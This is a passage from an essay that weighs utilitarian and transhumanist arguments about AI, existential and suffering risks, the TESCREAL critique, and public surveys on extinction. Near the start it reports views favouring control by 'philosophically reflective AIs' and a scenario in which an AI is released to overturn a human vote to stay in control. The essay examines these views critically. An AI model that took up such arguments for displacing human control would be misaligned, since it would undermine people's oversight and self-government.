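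One of its examples is a public that votes to keep humans in control of society. A utilitarian who believed that AIs would govern better might regard the vote as a disastrous "lock-in" and release an AI that could overturn it. The scenario is invented, but the attitude behind it has some basis. AI Frontiers quotes Matthew Adelstein, a utilitarian philosopher who argues for giving control to "philosophically reflective AIs" because they are more likely than humans to answer moral questions correctly. It also quotes Tom Davidson, a researcher who thinks a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover, though it acknowledges that he was comparing AI with a single human dictator, not with democracy.

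There is also some evidence that utilitarians care about something other than the human species. According to AI Frontiers, Bostrom's former institute in Oxford sometimes distinguished "x-risk", the threat to Earth-originating intelligent life, from "hx-risk", the threat to humans in particular. When effective altruists debated whether to work on "our" survival, the *Discussion Thread* defined "our" as all Earth-originating intelligent life, because most of the value in expected futures probably lies in worlds with flourishing digital minds.

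The evidence about AI companies is weaker, and much of it is biographical. AI Frontiers lists a marriage, a former marriage and a shared house that connect senior people at Anthropic to leading figures in effective altruism, and says effective altruists hold leading positions in alignment at OpenAI and DeepMind. Such ties make it likely that these people have heard utilitarian arguments, but not that they would act on the most extreme one.

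AI Frontiers supports its comparison between utilitarians and accelerationists with two estimates from Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley. Critch thinks about 10 per cent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AI will be "morally superior to ...", and about 5 per cent because it will be "more fit for survival". Both numbers appear to be personal impressions. In 2024, Critch drew on conversations with hundreds of colleagues for a similar estimate, writing that more than 1 per cent of AI developers, and maybe as many as 10 per cent, seemed to accept causing human extinction in the service of other goals.

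Critch's hundreds of conversations would be enough for a rough estimate if he had chosen the colleagues at random and asked them all the same question. But the people who discuss extinction with him may be unusual, and some who say that humanity deserves replacing may be joking or showing off. The 2024 range seems to have covered every motive he had met, including misanthropy and a feeling that AIs are our children. If 10 per cent now accept extinction for moral reasons and another 5 per cent for evolutionary ones, the total of 15 per cent is above the earlier range.

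Even if the figure of 10 per cent were accurate, it would not show how many of them were utilitarians. Someone might expect AI to be morally superior because it would be more honest or just, without adding up anyone's happiness. A commenter in *Given extinction worries* makes the looser claim that "a significant minority" of AI researchers see human extinction as a benefit, but gives no number.

Barnett's complaint also counts against AI Frontiers' warning. He criticises effective altruists for wanting to delay AI to protect humans, which he thinks is inconsistent with their utilitarianism. If he has described them correctly, many of the people AI Frontiers warns about have so far sided with human survival. This suggests that people who accept utilitarian premises often don't follow them as far as accepting replacement by AI, though it doesn't refute the warning, since a small group with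 control of a powerful AI could do great harm.

AI Frontiers calls for the American government to eventually block the influence of utilitarians within AI companies, and it recommends "Eigenism", a theory on which we should care about others according to how closely we are connected to them. On this theory, a mother may care more about her own child than about a stranger's, and humans may care more about each other than about AIs. But Shulman and Bostrom had already noticed a problem with such views. An AI that has worked beside a woman for ten years may be more closely connected to her than a stranger on the other side of the world is. If connection determines how much we should care, she should sometimes put the AI before the stranger.

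### When suffering counts for more

The happy machines in these arguments are only one possible population for a settled universe. Shulman and Bostrom point out that engineers could also create minds that feel more misery than any human can. Digital suffering would be easy to produce for the same reasons as digital happiness, and a careless owner could run a million copies of a miserable worker as easily as one.

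Negative utilitarianism, the view Raal attributed to Pearce, puts reducing suffering first or makes it the only aim. A weaker version gives suffering some fixed extra weight. Suppose a settled galaxy contains 100 units of happiness and 10 of suffering. With equal weights, it is worth 90 units. If suffering counts ten times as much as happiness, the galaxy is worth nothing, and at twenty times, it is worth −100. In that last case, settling a thousand such galaxies is a thousand times worse than settling one, so the large numbers that made Bostrom's future so attractive make it disastrous.

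Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, made an influential case for this worry in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*. Space settlers might spread wildlife to other planets, including vast numbers of animals that starve or get eaten soon after birth. They might run detailed simulations of people and animals for research or entertainment. Their computers might also contain simpler processes that suffer without anyone noticing. Tomasik thinks settling space would probably increase total suffering. But since so many people want it, he favours working with them to make the future more humane rather than trying to prevent it.

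A *suffering risk*, or s-risk, is a possible event that would cause vastly more suffering than has ever existed on Earth. Tomasik has argued that nearly successful work on AI alignment could create one. An AI that has learned most of what we value might fill the universe with minds like ours but misjudge which of their experiences are good. The result could be worse than that of an AI that cares only about paperclips, which has little reason to create such minds. Any estimate of how likely this is would be a guess, and an AI indifferent to our values might also create suffering minds if they were useful to it.

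In a 2018 paper, *Space colonization and suffering risks*, Émile Torres used suffering risks to criticise Bostrom's rule of minimising existential risk. Torres argued that as people spread through space, they would develop into different species with different bodies, minds and ideologies. They would be too far apart for any common government to keep the peace. Each civilisation would have to wonder whether its neighbours were preparing an attack, and might strike first. Since the result could be endless war with terrible weapons, Torres recommended delaying space settlement for as long as possible.

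But great distances might also make war less likely, because an attack would take centuries to arrive and its target would have little the attacker could use. Thorstad thought settlements light years apart might be safer from each other. Bostrom could add that a universe at permanent war would be an existential catastrophe by his own definition, since humanity would have realised its potential in a ruined form. On that reading, Torres has criticised the assumption that settling space means success but has not refuted the rule itself.

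Another problem with the rule is that it treats every existential catastrophe alike. Suppose one policy carries a 10 per cent chance of painless extinction, and another a 9 per cent chance that everyone, including billions of people not yet born, will live in torment for a million years. Someone who aimed only to minimise existential risk would choose the second. A total utilitarian would usually choose the first, because a future of torment is worse than no future, and almost anyone else would choose it too. Suffering risks therefore deserve separate attention even from people who give happiness and suffering equal weight.

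### Smart's weapon

The usual objection to negative utilitarianism is that it would justify killing everyone. The philosopher Ninian Smart, J. J. C. Smart's brother, made it in 1958 in reply to Karl Popper, who had proposed that we aim to reduce avoidable suffering instead of maximising happiness. Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive would otherwise suffer at least a little before dying naturally. If reducing suffering is all that matters, the ruler has a duty to use the weapon.

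Negative utilitarians can reply that no real weapon is like Smart's. An attempt to destroy the world would probably leave survivors in misery, and it would discredit everyone who wanted to reduce suffering. AI is an especially poor substitute for Smart's weapon because a misaligned AI that killed humanity could still spread through space and create suffering minds, for the same reason that Barnett thinks it could create happy ones. Someone who would welcome an asteroid that ended all suffering therefore wouldn't have the same reason to welcome a hostile superintelligence.

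These replies don't remove Smart's objection, since he could stipulate that the weapon works. But in *The World Destruction Argument*, the philosopher Simon Knutsson argues that traditional utilitarians can't consistently raise it. Their view also implies that it can be right to kill everyone, if the killer replaces the victims with beings whose total well-being is high enough to make up for the deaths.

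Knutsson's comparison is sometimes unfavourable to traditional utilitarianism. In a near-paradise where everyone has an excellent life and never suffers, a negative utilitarian has no reason to harm anyone, because there is no suffering to prevent. A traditional utilitarian who could painlessly replace the inhabitants with a slightly happier population would have to do so.

She might answer, as the negative utilitarian did, that nobody could be trusted to make such a decision and that the attempt would probably go wrong. That is a good reason not to kill anyone in practice, but it gives her no objection to Shiller's gradual replacement, since that requires no killing and people could abandon it halfway if it went badly.

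## Whether acting on the combined view raises or lowers the danger

Nobody can yet replace humanity with something happier, but people who accept milder parts of the combined view have been acting on them for more than twenty years by founding companies, paying for research and advising governments. Some critics believe this work has made a catastrophe more likely, including the kind these people most wanted to prevent.

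### Response risk

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp worked in the field they criticise. When they released the first version of *Democratising Risk* in 2021, Cremer was at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and Kemp was at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge.

The idea of *response risk* comes from climate science, where it means the danger created by what people do about a threat. For example, spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere could mask global warming without doing much direct harm. But if a war or a solar flare stopped the spraying for a long time, the masked warming would arrive very quickly, probably with catastrophic effects.

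Cremer and Kemp think the techno-utopian approach to existential risk has the same weakness. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The approach combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Together, these imply that a technologically mature future could contain enormous value, and that we have an overwhelming duty not to lose it.
2. A civilisation that gives up advanced technology loses that future as surely as one that dies out. Somebody therefore has to build the technology, however dangerous it is.
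3. Since the stakes are astronomical, almost any measure that improves the odds can seem justified, including measures that democracies normally forbid.
4. People who follow this advice may build the machine that kills everyone, or help to create a permanent tyranny while trying to prevent something worse.

The field's estimates imply that nearly all the danger comes from technology. If so, the obvious precaution is to stop building the most dangerous technologies. Yet Cremer and Kemp found that researchers in the field rarely asked how to halt dangerous research. Ord considers AI the greatest risk of the century, but in *The Precipice* he recommends research on aligned AI rather than a moratorium or democratic control.

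They suspect that many of these scholars are technological determinists, who think technology follows its own path whatever people decide. Bostrom conjectured that unless development stops altogether, humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability. Others argue that military and economic competition has much the same effect, because a country that renounces a powerful technology loses to one that doesn't.

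Cremer and Kemp's counterexample is weather modification. During the Vietnam War, the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon season to disrupt its enemy's supply lines. A 1976 convention banned the hostile use of such techniques and seems to have curtailed further research. Rival powers can therefore give up a military technology. But a longer monsoon is far less useful to an army than a machine that could do most kinds of work would be, so this is weak evidence that rival powers would give up AI.

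The combined view also doesn't require anyone to hurry. Only a permanent halt would forfeit a mature future, and by Bostrom's figures a total utilitarian should accept a delay of ten million years to reduce existential risk by one percentage point. Someone who accepts all three pillars and thinks a pause is feasible has a strong reason to want one. Cremer and Kemp's argument relies heavily on determinism, which people can reject without giving up their hopes for posthumans.

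Transhumanism and utilitarianism still affect the decision if a pause might never end. Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving AI, and a strict ban would raise this to 90 per cent but has a one in five chance of becoming permanent. Someone who regards permanent stagnation as nearly worthless will reject the ban, because it lowers the chance of a future they value from 80 per cent to 72 per cent (four-fifths of 90). The ban is acceptable to someone who would be content with a billion peaceful years on Earth, since they value survival even if the ban never ends.

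### Freedom tags and air strikes

Cremer and Kemp's main example of an exceptional measure comes from Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which considers what to do if a new invention lets small groups destroy civilisation. One of Bostrom's cases is "easy nukes", weapons of mass destruction that almost anyone could make. He describes a system in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Officials watch the recordings with the help of AI, and can send police or drones to stop a suspect. Cremer and Kemp point out that the article has a box of policy implications, so this was more than a thought experiment. Much earlier, Bostrom had written that if a country decided to develop nanobots capable of destroying the biosphere, outside international control, this would be an act of aggression that could justify a pre-emptive attack.

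Governments have a poor record with emergency powers. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001, and its provisions became the basis of a lasting surveillance network. In response to the threat of nuclear war, the country gave the president sole authority to order a nuclear attack and built up a system of military secrecy that did little, as far as is clear, to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters that found more deaths where governments had more emergency provisions, even after controlling for the size and severity of the disaster. That could be partly because badly governed countries are more likely both to have such provisions and to handle disasters badly.

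The officials involved feared terrorists and Soviet missiles. They did not have to believe in posthumans or count future lives, so these cases show that the fear of mass death is enough to make governments overreach. Total utilitarianism adds a reason to accept very great harm for very small reductions in risk. A utilitarian who values a one-in-a-million cut in the risk of extinction at ten billion future lives could justify a measure that killed a billion people. Cremer and Kemp think a diverse group of citizens would almost certainly refuse such a trade.

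Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes permanent tyranny. If a surveillance system removed a 2 per cent risk of extinction but created a 3 per cent risk of permanent tyranny, building it would violate his rule of minimising existential risk. The rule gives much less protection against a tyranny that lasts only a century or two.

Haydn Belfield, who worked at the same Cambridge centre as Kemp, had already answered several of these criticisms when Torres made them in a short book. In *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'* (2021), he concedes that many of them are right about Bostrom, but argues that Ord and other recent longtermists have avoided the problems. Ord wants humanity to reach safety first and then hold a "Long Reflection" on its future. Supporters of the reflection propose postponing transhumanist enhancement and large-scale space settlement until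 it is over. Belfield writes that longtermists wouldn't have to regard it as a catastrophe if people then decided to stay human and remain on Earth.

He also thinks Bostrom is worried about the wrong people. Nuclear weapons, biological weapons and climate change have come mainly from armies and large companies, and he expects the dangers of AI to come from the same sources. He therefore thinks watching every private citizen would have little benefit and enormous downsides. Cremer and Kemp agree about who creates the risks, and add that those organisations often control the surveillance equipment.

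Belfield's reply shows that a longtermist can reject freedom tags for now. But his argument rests on costs and benefits, so he would have to change his answer if anyone with a microwave oven could make a nuclear bomb. To the charge that longtermists would commit mass murder to prevent extinction, he replies that every form of consequentialism faces this familiar objection, and that it is an odd one to raise against people who care so much about peace and disarmament. Cremer and Kemp doubt that the Long Reflection solves the problem, because humanity would already have to choose between conflicting values to reach safety.

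As Ozy Brennan recounts in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Yudkowsky supports an international treaty that would permit military strikes on countries that develop forbidden AI, even nuclear powers. Torres considers this reckless. Brennan replies that governments have weighed the risk of nuclear war against other dangers since 1945, and that the moratorium on AI research Torres wants would also have to be enforced.

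The same difficulty applies to Cremer and Kemp, who treat bans as a simpler alternative to the field's usual advice. If a rival badly wants the forbidden technology, a ban requires inspectors and penalties, which also bring response risks. Their remedy is to let ordinary citizens deliberate about which risks to take. They cite evidence that democracies prevent famines and are less likely to go to war. They also mention the common complaint that citizens are far too cautious about nuclear power and genetically modified crops. Excessive caution about a technology that might kill everyone is easier to correct than insufficient caution.

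### The charge of eugenics

In a 2024 paper, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Torres make the broader accusation that seven overlapping ideologies drive the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people at nearly any intellectual task. They call these ideologies TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism (a vision of intelligence spreading through space), rationalism (the community Yudkowsky founded to improve people's reasoning), effective altruism and longtermism. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page on the website of DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, they write that the thinking behind the goal of building AGI has its roots in the "Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century".

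Gebru and Torres distinguish two waves of eugenics, according to Jaiswal's (2025) summary of their paper. The first, which began with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century, tried to improve the human stock by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others. The second began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering raised the prospect of improving people within a single generation. Gebru and Torres claim that the seven ideologies share this ancestry, an expectation of either paradise or doom, discriminatory attitudes, and the support of very rich people. They do not claim that everyone who works on AGI holds these beliefs.

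Julian Huxley, to whom Bostrom traced the word "transhumanism", was president of the British Eugenics Society. But a digest of the paper by Globaia dates the movement to the late 1980s, some thirty years after Huxley used the word. To show that Huxley's transhumanism led to the later movement, a historian would have to trace what the Extropians took from him.

Even if these ideas were proven to descend from eugenics, that would not make them harmful now. Galton also introduced the statistical concept of correlation, and nobody considers it discriminatory for that reason. His influence would matter if people today had kept the assumptions that made eugenics cruel. Gebru and Torres say they have, citing offensive statements by leading figures, support for the political scientist Charles Murray, and a preoccupation with IQ. Such statements count against the people who made them, but finding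 out whether the attitudes are as pervasive as Gebru and Torres claim would require a survey comparing these communities with other people of similar age, education and profession.

Enhancement could also be unjust for reasons unrelated to the history of eugenics. Cremer and Kemp warn that it might produce a caste system in which an enhanced elite rules everyone else. Unlike the old eugenicists, who wanted to control who had children, Bostrom wants people to be free to refuse enhancement. But that freedom would be worth little if employers hired only enhanced people.

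Gebru and Torres have other complaints about AI companies that don't depend on the ancestry of these ideas either. One is that nobody can test a system meant for every possible use, whereas an engineer can test whether a system reads X-rays accurately. Another is that large models consume a great deal of energy, and the people who suffer most from this and from the models' errors are often already badly off. According to Jaiswal, Gebru and Torres add that talk of extinction lets companies call themselves safety organisations while they release unsafe products.

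### Shared hopes and opposite advice

James Hughes, who proposed democratic transhumanism, and the computer scientist Eli Sennesh replied in *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*. In *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*, Torres calls their charge of conspiracy theory "risible", because the thesis only describes which ideologies gave rise to the outlook of Silicon Valley. Torres adds that Hughes and Sennesh wrote before Gebru and Torres had published anything on the subject, and relied on a handful of social media posts.

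That complaint about their evidence is fair, but Hughes's own career is a problem for the thesis. Torres says the core of the bundle is a *libertarian* transhumanism, whereas Hughes wanted governments to regulate new technologies and distribute them fairly. He and Sennesh were still making a futurist case in Bungacast's 2025 interview *Are We Living in Fast Times?*, which also discussed the limits of "bourgeois futurism". A transhumanist of this kind can want longer lives for everyone without wanting private companies to race to AGI.

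Brennan accepts that many arguments in Silicon Valley rest on common assumptions that outsiders may not notice. Republicans and Democrats also share many beliefs that would stand out to a medieval peasant, such as that citizens should choose their leaders by voting. Brennan thinks Torres wrongly treats the premises of a debate as a creed that everyone in it accepts. Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen both expect AI to shape the future of intelligent life. Yudkowsky wants people to stop building it because he thinks it will kill us, while Andreessen thinks that if it is delayed, people it could have saved will die.

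In *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*, Torres compares Yudkowsky with the accelerationist Guillaume Verdon and says the only significant difference between them is that Yudkowsky wants AI to share our values. Torres quotes Yudkowsky as saying that he would ultimately sacrifice all of humanity if this were the only reliable way to bring about superintelligences that care about each other and have fun. Torres concludes that the quarrel between the two men shows the "narcissism of small differences".

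The two men may well hope for a similar future a million years from now. But people who share a goal can still disagree about how to reach it if only one of them thinks a particular route is unsafe. Whether the two men's ideas are dangerous depends mainly on what they advise now, and their advice is almost completely opposed.

Brennan thinks the real dispute between Torres and the longtermists is about facts. People who expect AI to threaten human survival within thirty years will worry about AI, and people who don't will worry more about the climate. Brennan is right about how people rank risks, but leaves out the disagreement about what would count as a loss if everyone survived.

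### Warnings that recruited builders

Torres's best evidence concerns how the AI companies began. Yudkowsky's institute hired Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel had got the term from a former employee, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. Yudkowsky also founded the Singularity Summit with Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel, and Torres says the summit helped DeepMind get its first funding from Thiel. According to Torres, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, was an early effective altruist who took up AI because of Kurzweil and Yudkowsky.

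Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, went further in a 2023 Twitter post about Yudkowsky, who wanted OpenAI to stop. He said that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, by getting many people interested in it, helping DeepMind get funding and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. What he said about DeepMind fits Torres's account. The same people have also sometimes funded both AI safety and AI development. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the centre where Kemp worked, led Anthropic's first large investment round.

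A warning about superintelligence can easily increase the danger. Persuading an ambitious engineer that superintelligence is possible and will decide the future of the world gives him a reason to be careful, but also a reason to build it first, especially if he trusts himself more than his rivals.

The same advocates prompted most of the early research on making AI safe. Cremer and Kemp calculated that by December 2021 the foundation Open Philanthropy had awarded $196 million in grants for work on potential risks from AI, though not all of those risks were existential. Some of the people who had heard the warnings later asked the industry to slow down. In July 2026 employees of AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". In September Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" proposed placing outside evaluators in the companies, coordinating the industry's pace and seeking global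 cooperation.

Safety research is hard to count as wholly beneficial. In 2017 Paul Christiano and other researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI systems on people's judgements of their behaviour, which they hoped would help make AI do what people want. Companies later used the same approach to turn language models into chatbots that the public found useful. These chatbots attracted customers and investors, which helped speed up the AI race.

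Whether the early advocates raised or lowered the danger depends on quantities nobody has measured. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that they brought dangerous AI forward by five years, and that each of those years would otherwise have cut the remaining risk by 10 per cent. Losing those years makes the risk about 1.7 times as high, and the research the advocates prompted would have to remove about 41 per cent of this higher risk to offset the loss. However, the five years would have reduced the risk only if somebody had spent them on safety, and perhaps nobody would have done so without the advocates.

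### Ideas, profit and curiosity

The links between people don't establish that transhumanist or utilitarian ideas caused the race. Showing that would require evidence that the founders would not have pursued general AI without those ideas, and that nobody else would have done so soon afterwards.

There are reasons to doubt both claims. Good wanted an ultraintelligent machine in the 1960s without relying on either idea, and many researchers are simply curious whether they can make a machine think. Companies also stood to make money from building one. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* dates the revival of interest in AGI to the 2010s, when companies such as OpenAI took up the term, which later became central to their marketing. Naked Capitalism's *Silicon Valley Ideologies as a Lens for Viewing Current Events* (2025) quotes Torres as saying that building AGI was at first about utopia rather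 than profit, though profit has since become a significant driver.

These accounts are compatible if a few people started early because of the ideas and many more joined later because of the money. The ideas could then have been decisive in 2010 and matter much less now. Persuading every AI executive to abandon transhumanism would not end the race if their shareholders still expected to profit from it.

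Private letters and pitches to investors from the companies' first years would be better evidence than what the founders said later, when they had reputations to protect. It would also help to compare companies whose leaders held these beliefs with companies whose leaders didn't. If both kinds built the same systems at the same speed once computers became powerful enough, the beliefs probably made little difference.

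A founder's motives are easiest to infer when his beliefs and the pursuit of profit would lead to different decisions. If he kept funding general AI when a narrower product would have earned more, he was probably not acting for profit alone, though he may have been motivated by curiosity rather than utopian beliefs.

The claim that these ideas encouraged caution has to meet the same standard. If Torres is right that Yudkowsky's writings drew Amodei into AI, they are also a likely source of his wish to slow it down, and it would be arbitrary to blame them for one and ignore the other. But an essay by the head of a leading company does not by itself slow development. Public alarm or the prospect of regulation could have prompted the same essay, and a rule that binds everyone may benefit whichever company is ahead. A company's decision to give up a profitable system because its leaders feared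 for humanity's future, when no law or public scandal required it, would be much stronger evidence.

### Smarter people, or kinder ones

The philosopher Mark Walker draws the opposite conclusion from humanity's poor record with dangerous inventions. In *Ship of Fools*, he argues that transhumanism is the best bet for preventing the extinction of civilisation, because posthumans would be better at surviving than we are. He thinks giving godlike technology to creatures with our present abilities is risky, so we should improve those abilities.

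Enhancing people lowers the danger only if the enhanced people arrive before the technology they are supposed to manage. Some of the tools could also add to the danger, since better gene editing could help terrorists design more dangerous viruses as well as help parents have cleverer children.

Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, who also favour enhancement, have a more basic objection. They point out that it is usually much easier to do great harm than great good, so making people cleverer without making them kinder increases the number who could cause a disaster. Suppose one person in a million would destroy the world if they could. The chance that at least one person would do it is about 0.1 per cent if a thousand people have the ability, and 63 per cent if a million do.

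Persson and Savulescu conclude that we urgently need *moral* enhancement, which would use biological means as well as education to strengthen dispositions such as altruism and a sense of justice. It would have to be extremely effective. In the example, halving the proportion of would-be destroyers still leaves a 39 per cent chance of disaster, and bringing that chance back to 0.1 per cent requires cutting the proportion a thousandfold. The people who most need the treatment would also be the least likely to volunteer. Persson and Savulescu once suggested that it should be obligatory if it were ever safe, like fluoride in the water. Giving a government the power to alter its citizens' characters is the sort of remedy that worries Cremer and Kemp.

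Yudkowsky and Soares make a narrower proposal in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They want the world to stop developing superintelligence and use biotechnology to make some people considerably more intelligent, so that those people can work out how to build it safely. Enhancing a thousand researchers would create far fewer potential destroyers than enhancing a million members of the public, but it would also create a small elite on whom everyone else depended.

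Their plan needs a long pause. A child born next year with improved genes would probably not be doing useful research until the 2050s. Enhancing adults would be faster, but nobody knows how to do it to the degree the plan requires. If the pause ended early, after ten years, the world might have gained little more than the delay. Yudkowsky and Soares still show clearly that transhumanist hopes needn't lead to haste, because they want to use one transhumanist technology to postpone another.

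### Choosing the order

Their proposal is a drastic case of *differential technological development*, which Bostrom put forward in his 2002 paper on existential risk. It means speeding up technologies that reduce risk and slowing down those that increase it, so that the protection arrives first. Suppose a method for designing deadly viruses is five years away and a cheap sensor for detecting new germs is ten years away. If governments delay the method by three years and bring the sensor forward by three, the sensor will arrive a year before the method instead of five years after it.

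This is a middle course between the accelerationists, who want everything sooner, and Torres, who has called for slowing or halting technological innovation. Brennan objects that a complete halt would be catastrophic for many people now alive. Only about half of all children used to reach the age of 15, compared with 96 per cent today, and premature babies and people who need ventilators depend on machines that earlier critics of technology might have done without. Brennan suggests that Torres may mean only technologies with an outsized risk of harm, in which case Torres and Bostrom agree.

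Cremer and Kemp doubt that anyone can tell years in advance which unbuilt technologies will be most dangerous. They also don't see why adjusting the speed of many connected technologies worldwide would be easier than banning a few.

Bostrom's own advice supports the first doubt. In the early 2000s he used this reasoning to argue for developing superintelligence soon, partly so that it could protect us from advanced nanotechnology. More than twenty years later, self-replicating nanobots still look remote and superintelligence looks much closer. Anyone who had followed his advice would have hastened the nearer danger to guard against a more distant one.

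The second doubt is less convincing, because a ban is a way of slowing one technology while others continue. A government that forbade the training of more powerful general AI and doubled its spending on vaccines would be practising a very simple form of differential development. The ban would not require stopping technology as a whole, which Belfield says supporters of differential development usually assume is impossible. He shares that assumption but thinks people may reasonably question it.

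Gebru and Torres, like Bostrom, recommend changing what people build, though they reject nearly everything else in his outlook. They want researchers to work on well-defined systems with limited purposes instead of general ones. A transhumanist who fears superintelligence could support the same policy for now, although she, unlike Gebru and Torres, would hope to lift the restriction one day. Neither side could apply the policy mechanically, because a method such as Christiano's can make a system both safer and more profitable, and whoever sets the rules would have to guess which effect will be larger.

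## How far the case for concern stands without either idea

Gebru and Torres reject both transhumanism and total utilitarianism, yet they want researchers to stop building general AI systems. People can evidently reach cautious conclusions for other reasons. Those reasons are important in politics, because few people seem to hold the two ideas.

### Who holds them

Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which 23.6 per cent of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of views that includes utilitarianism. David Bourget and David Chalmers ran that survey in 2009, with 931 philosophers from 99 departments. They repeated it in 2020 and reported the results in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023). This time 30.6 per cent accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, compared with 37 per cent for virtue ethics, which starts from good character, and 32.1 per cent for deontology, which starts from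 duties and rights. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and only 21.4 per cent chose consequentialism alone.

This doesn't mean that consequentialism is spreading. The 2020 survey covered a broader group of philosophers and made it easier to endorse several views, and its main figures exclude people who skipped the question. Fewer than a quarter of the 7,685 philosophers invited completed it, and nearly all of them worked in English-speaking countries or published in English.

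Many consequentialists are not total utilitarians. In the same survey, 77 per cent said they would not enter Nozick's "experience machine", which simulates a lifetime of pleasant experiences, and 13 per cent said they would. A classical utilitarian might stay outside to help other people, but she should see nothing wrong with life inside. Only 22 per cent thought one ought to push a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. These answers do not measure support for the total view, but they suggest that most philosophers do not think one should always maximise happiness.

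The evidence about transhumanists is thinner. The World Transhumanist Association surveyed its members in 2004, 2005 and 2007. According to Hughes (2007), in *H+ and Religion*, the first two surveys drew more than 1,100 responses, and a little under half of the respondents lived in the United States. The 2007 survey covered 760 members, most of them male. IEET reports that a survey by the Terasem Movement found that most transhumanists were white, male, urban and educated, but disagreed sharply about politics.

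Reynolds (2008), a critic of the movement, noted in *Transhumanists as Nihilists* that only 46 per cent of respondents in the 2007 results agreed that humans and posthumans could live together in one society. He inferred that a majority expected serious conflict, though some of the remaining 54 per cent may have been unsure.

All these surveys describe people who identified with a small movement. They leave out people who share part of its outlook but have never heard the word "transhumanism", such as someone who would gladly take a pill against ageing.

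### Eighty per cent or everyone

Experiments on the general public give a better idea of how much the two ideas contribute to concern about extinction. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, first asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78 per cent said yes. They averaged 6.0 on a scale from 1 to 7 when asked how strongly they felt that it needs to be prevented. But they averaged 4.45, close to the midpoint of 4, when asked whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence. Most of these people cared about extinction without clearly accepting the premise that makes it so bad on the total view.

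The main experiment adapted Parfit's comparison of the two wars. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 per cent of the world's population, and one that kills everybody. Schubert and his colleagues chose 80 per cent instead of Parfit's 99 to make recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dying or the one between 80 per cent and everyone dying. Those who chose the second counted as finding extinction *uniquely bad*.

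Each participant saw one of five versions:

- The control version described the three outcomes and nothing else.
- In the animal version, the catastrophe killed zebras instead of people.
- In the sterilisation version, nobody died, but 80 or 100 per cent of people could no longer have children.
- The "salience" version asked participants to remember the long-term consequences, and pointed out that humanity could have a long future if some people survived.
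- In the utopian version, humanity lived for a very long time, without war, crime or depression, unless everyone died. If 80 per cent died, the survivors recovered and reached the same future.

The table shows the share of participants who found extinction uniquely bad. The last column covers 71 people who named existential risk as their most important cause. Most of them were presumably effective altruists, since the researchers recruited through that movement's newsletter and related groups.

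| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People devoted to existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not tested | not tested |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | not tested | not tested |
| Long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | not tested | not tested |
| Utopian future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The British sample had 1,251 people, the American sample 855, and the student sample 196. Nearly all the differences from the control version were statistically significant. The two exceptions were the sterilisation version in the American sample, which narrowly missed the usual threshold, and the utopian version among people devoted to existential risk, most of whom found extinction uniquely bad even in the control version.

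Schubert and colleagues concluded that a focus on the victims explains why people give less weight to the loss of the future when those victims are human and die at once. Reminding British participants of the long-term consequences raised the share who found extinction uniquely bad by 27 percentage points, and describing a utopia raised it by another 26. In America the increases were 21 and 27 points. The prospect of a wonderful future thus added about as much as the reminder in Britain and more in America.

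That supports the idea that transhumanist hopes account for much of what persuades people, but the utopian version changed several things at once. It presented the survivors' recovery as certain, whereas the reminder presented it only as possible. It also added that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. Some participants may have responded more to the certainty of recovery, or to the loss of knowledge and culture, than to the happiness.

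The utopia also did not mention posthumans or require anyone to upload their mind or live for a thousand years. A socialist or a Christian could hope for a world without war and misery. The experiment shows the appeal of a much better future, and transhumanism offers one version of that future. A description that included digital minds might have persuaded fewer people.

The percentages also leave out everyone who ranked the outcomes in an unexpected order, including a third of the Oxford students in the control group. If we count those people as not finding extinction uniquely bad, the British figures fall from 23 to 19 per cent for the control version and from 77 to 67 per cent for the utopian version, so the utopia still makes a large difference.

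The people devoted to existential risk thought extinction uniquely bad without such prompting. They may have taken up the cause because they already held this view, or they may have learned it from the arguments of Parfit and Bostrom after they joined. A survey taken at one time can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Teaching people to multiply

A more recent study, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), suggests that arguments about expected value do little to change people's priorities. It did not repeat the comparison of three outcomes, but it confirmed the simpler finding that most people think extinction would be bad. Between 66 and 70 per cent said so in two American samples and a Chinese one, while 7 to 9 per cent thought it would be good. The reasons people endorsed most strongly were the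 loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who would die.

When the researchers asked one American sample about extinction alone, 63 per cent agreed that preventing it should be society's very highest priority. Another sample ranked it against seven other issues, and it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. People's answers evidently depend a great deal on whether the question mentions other issues.

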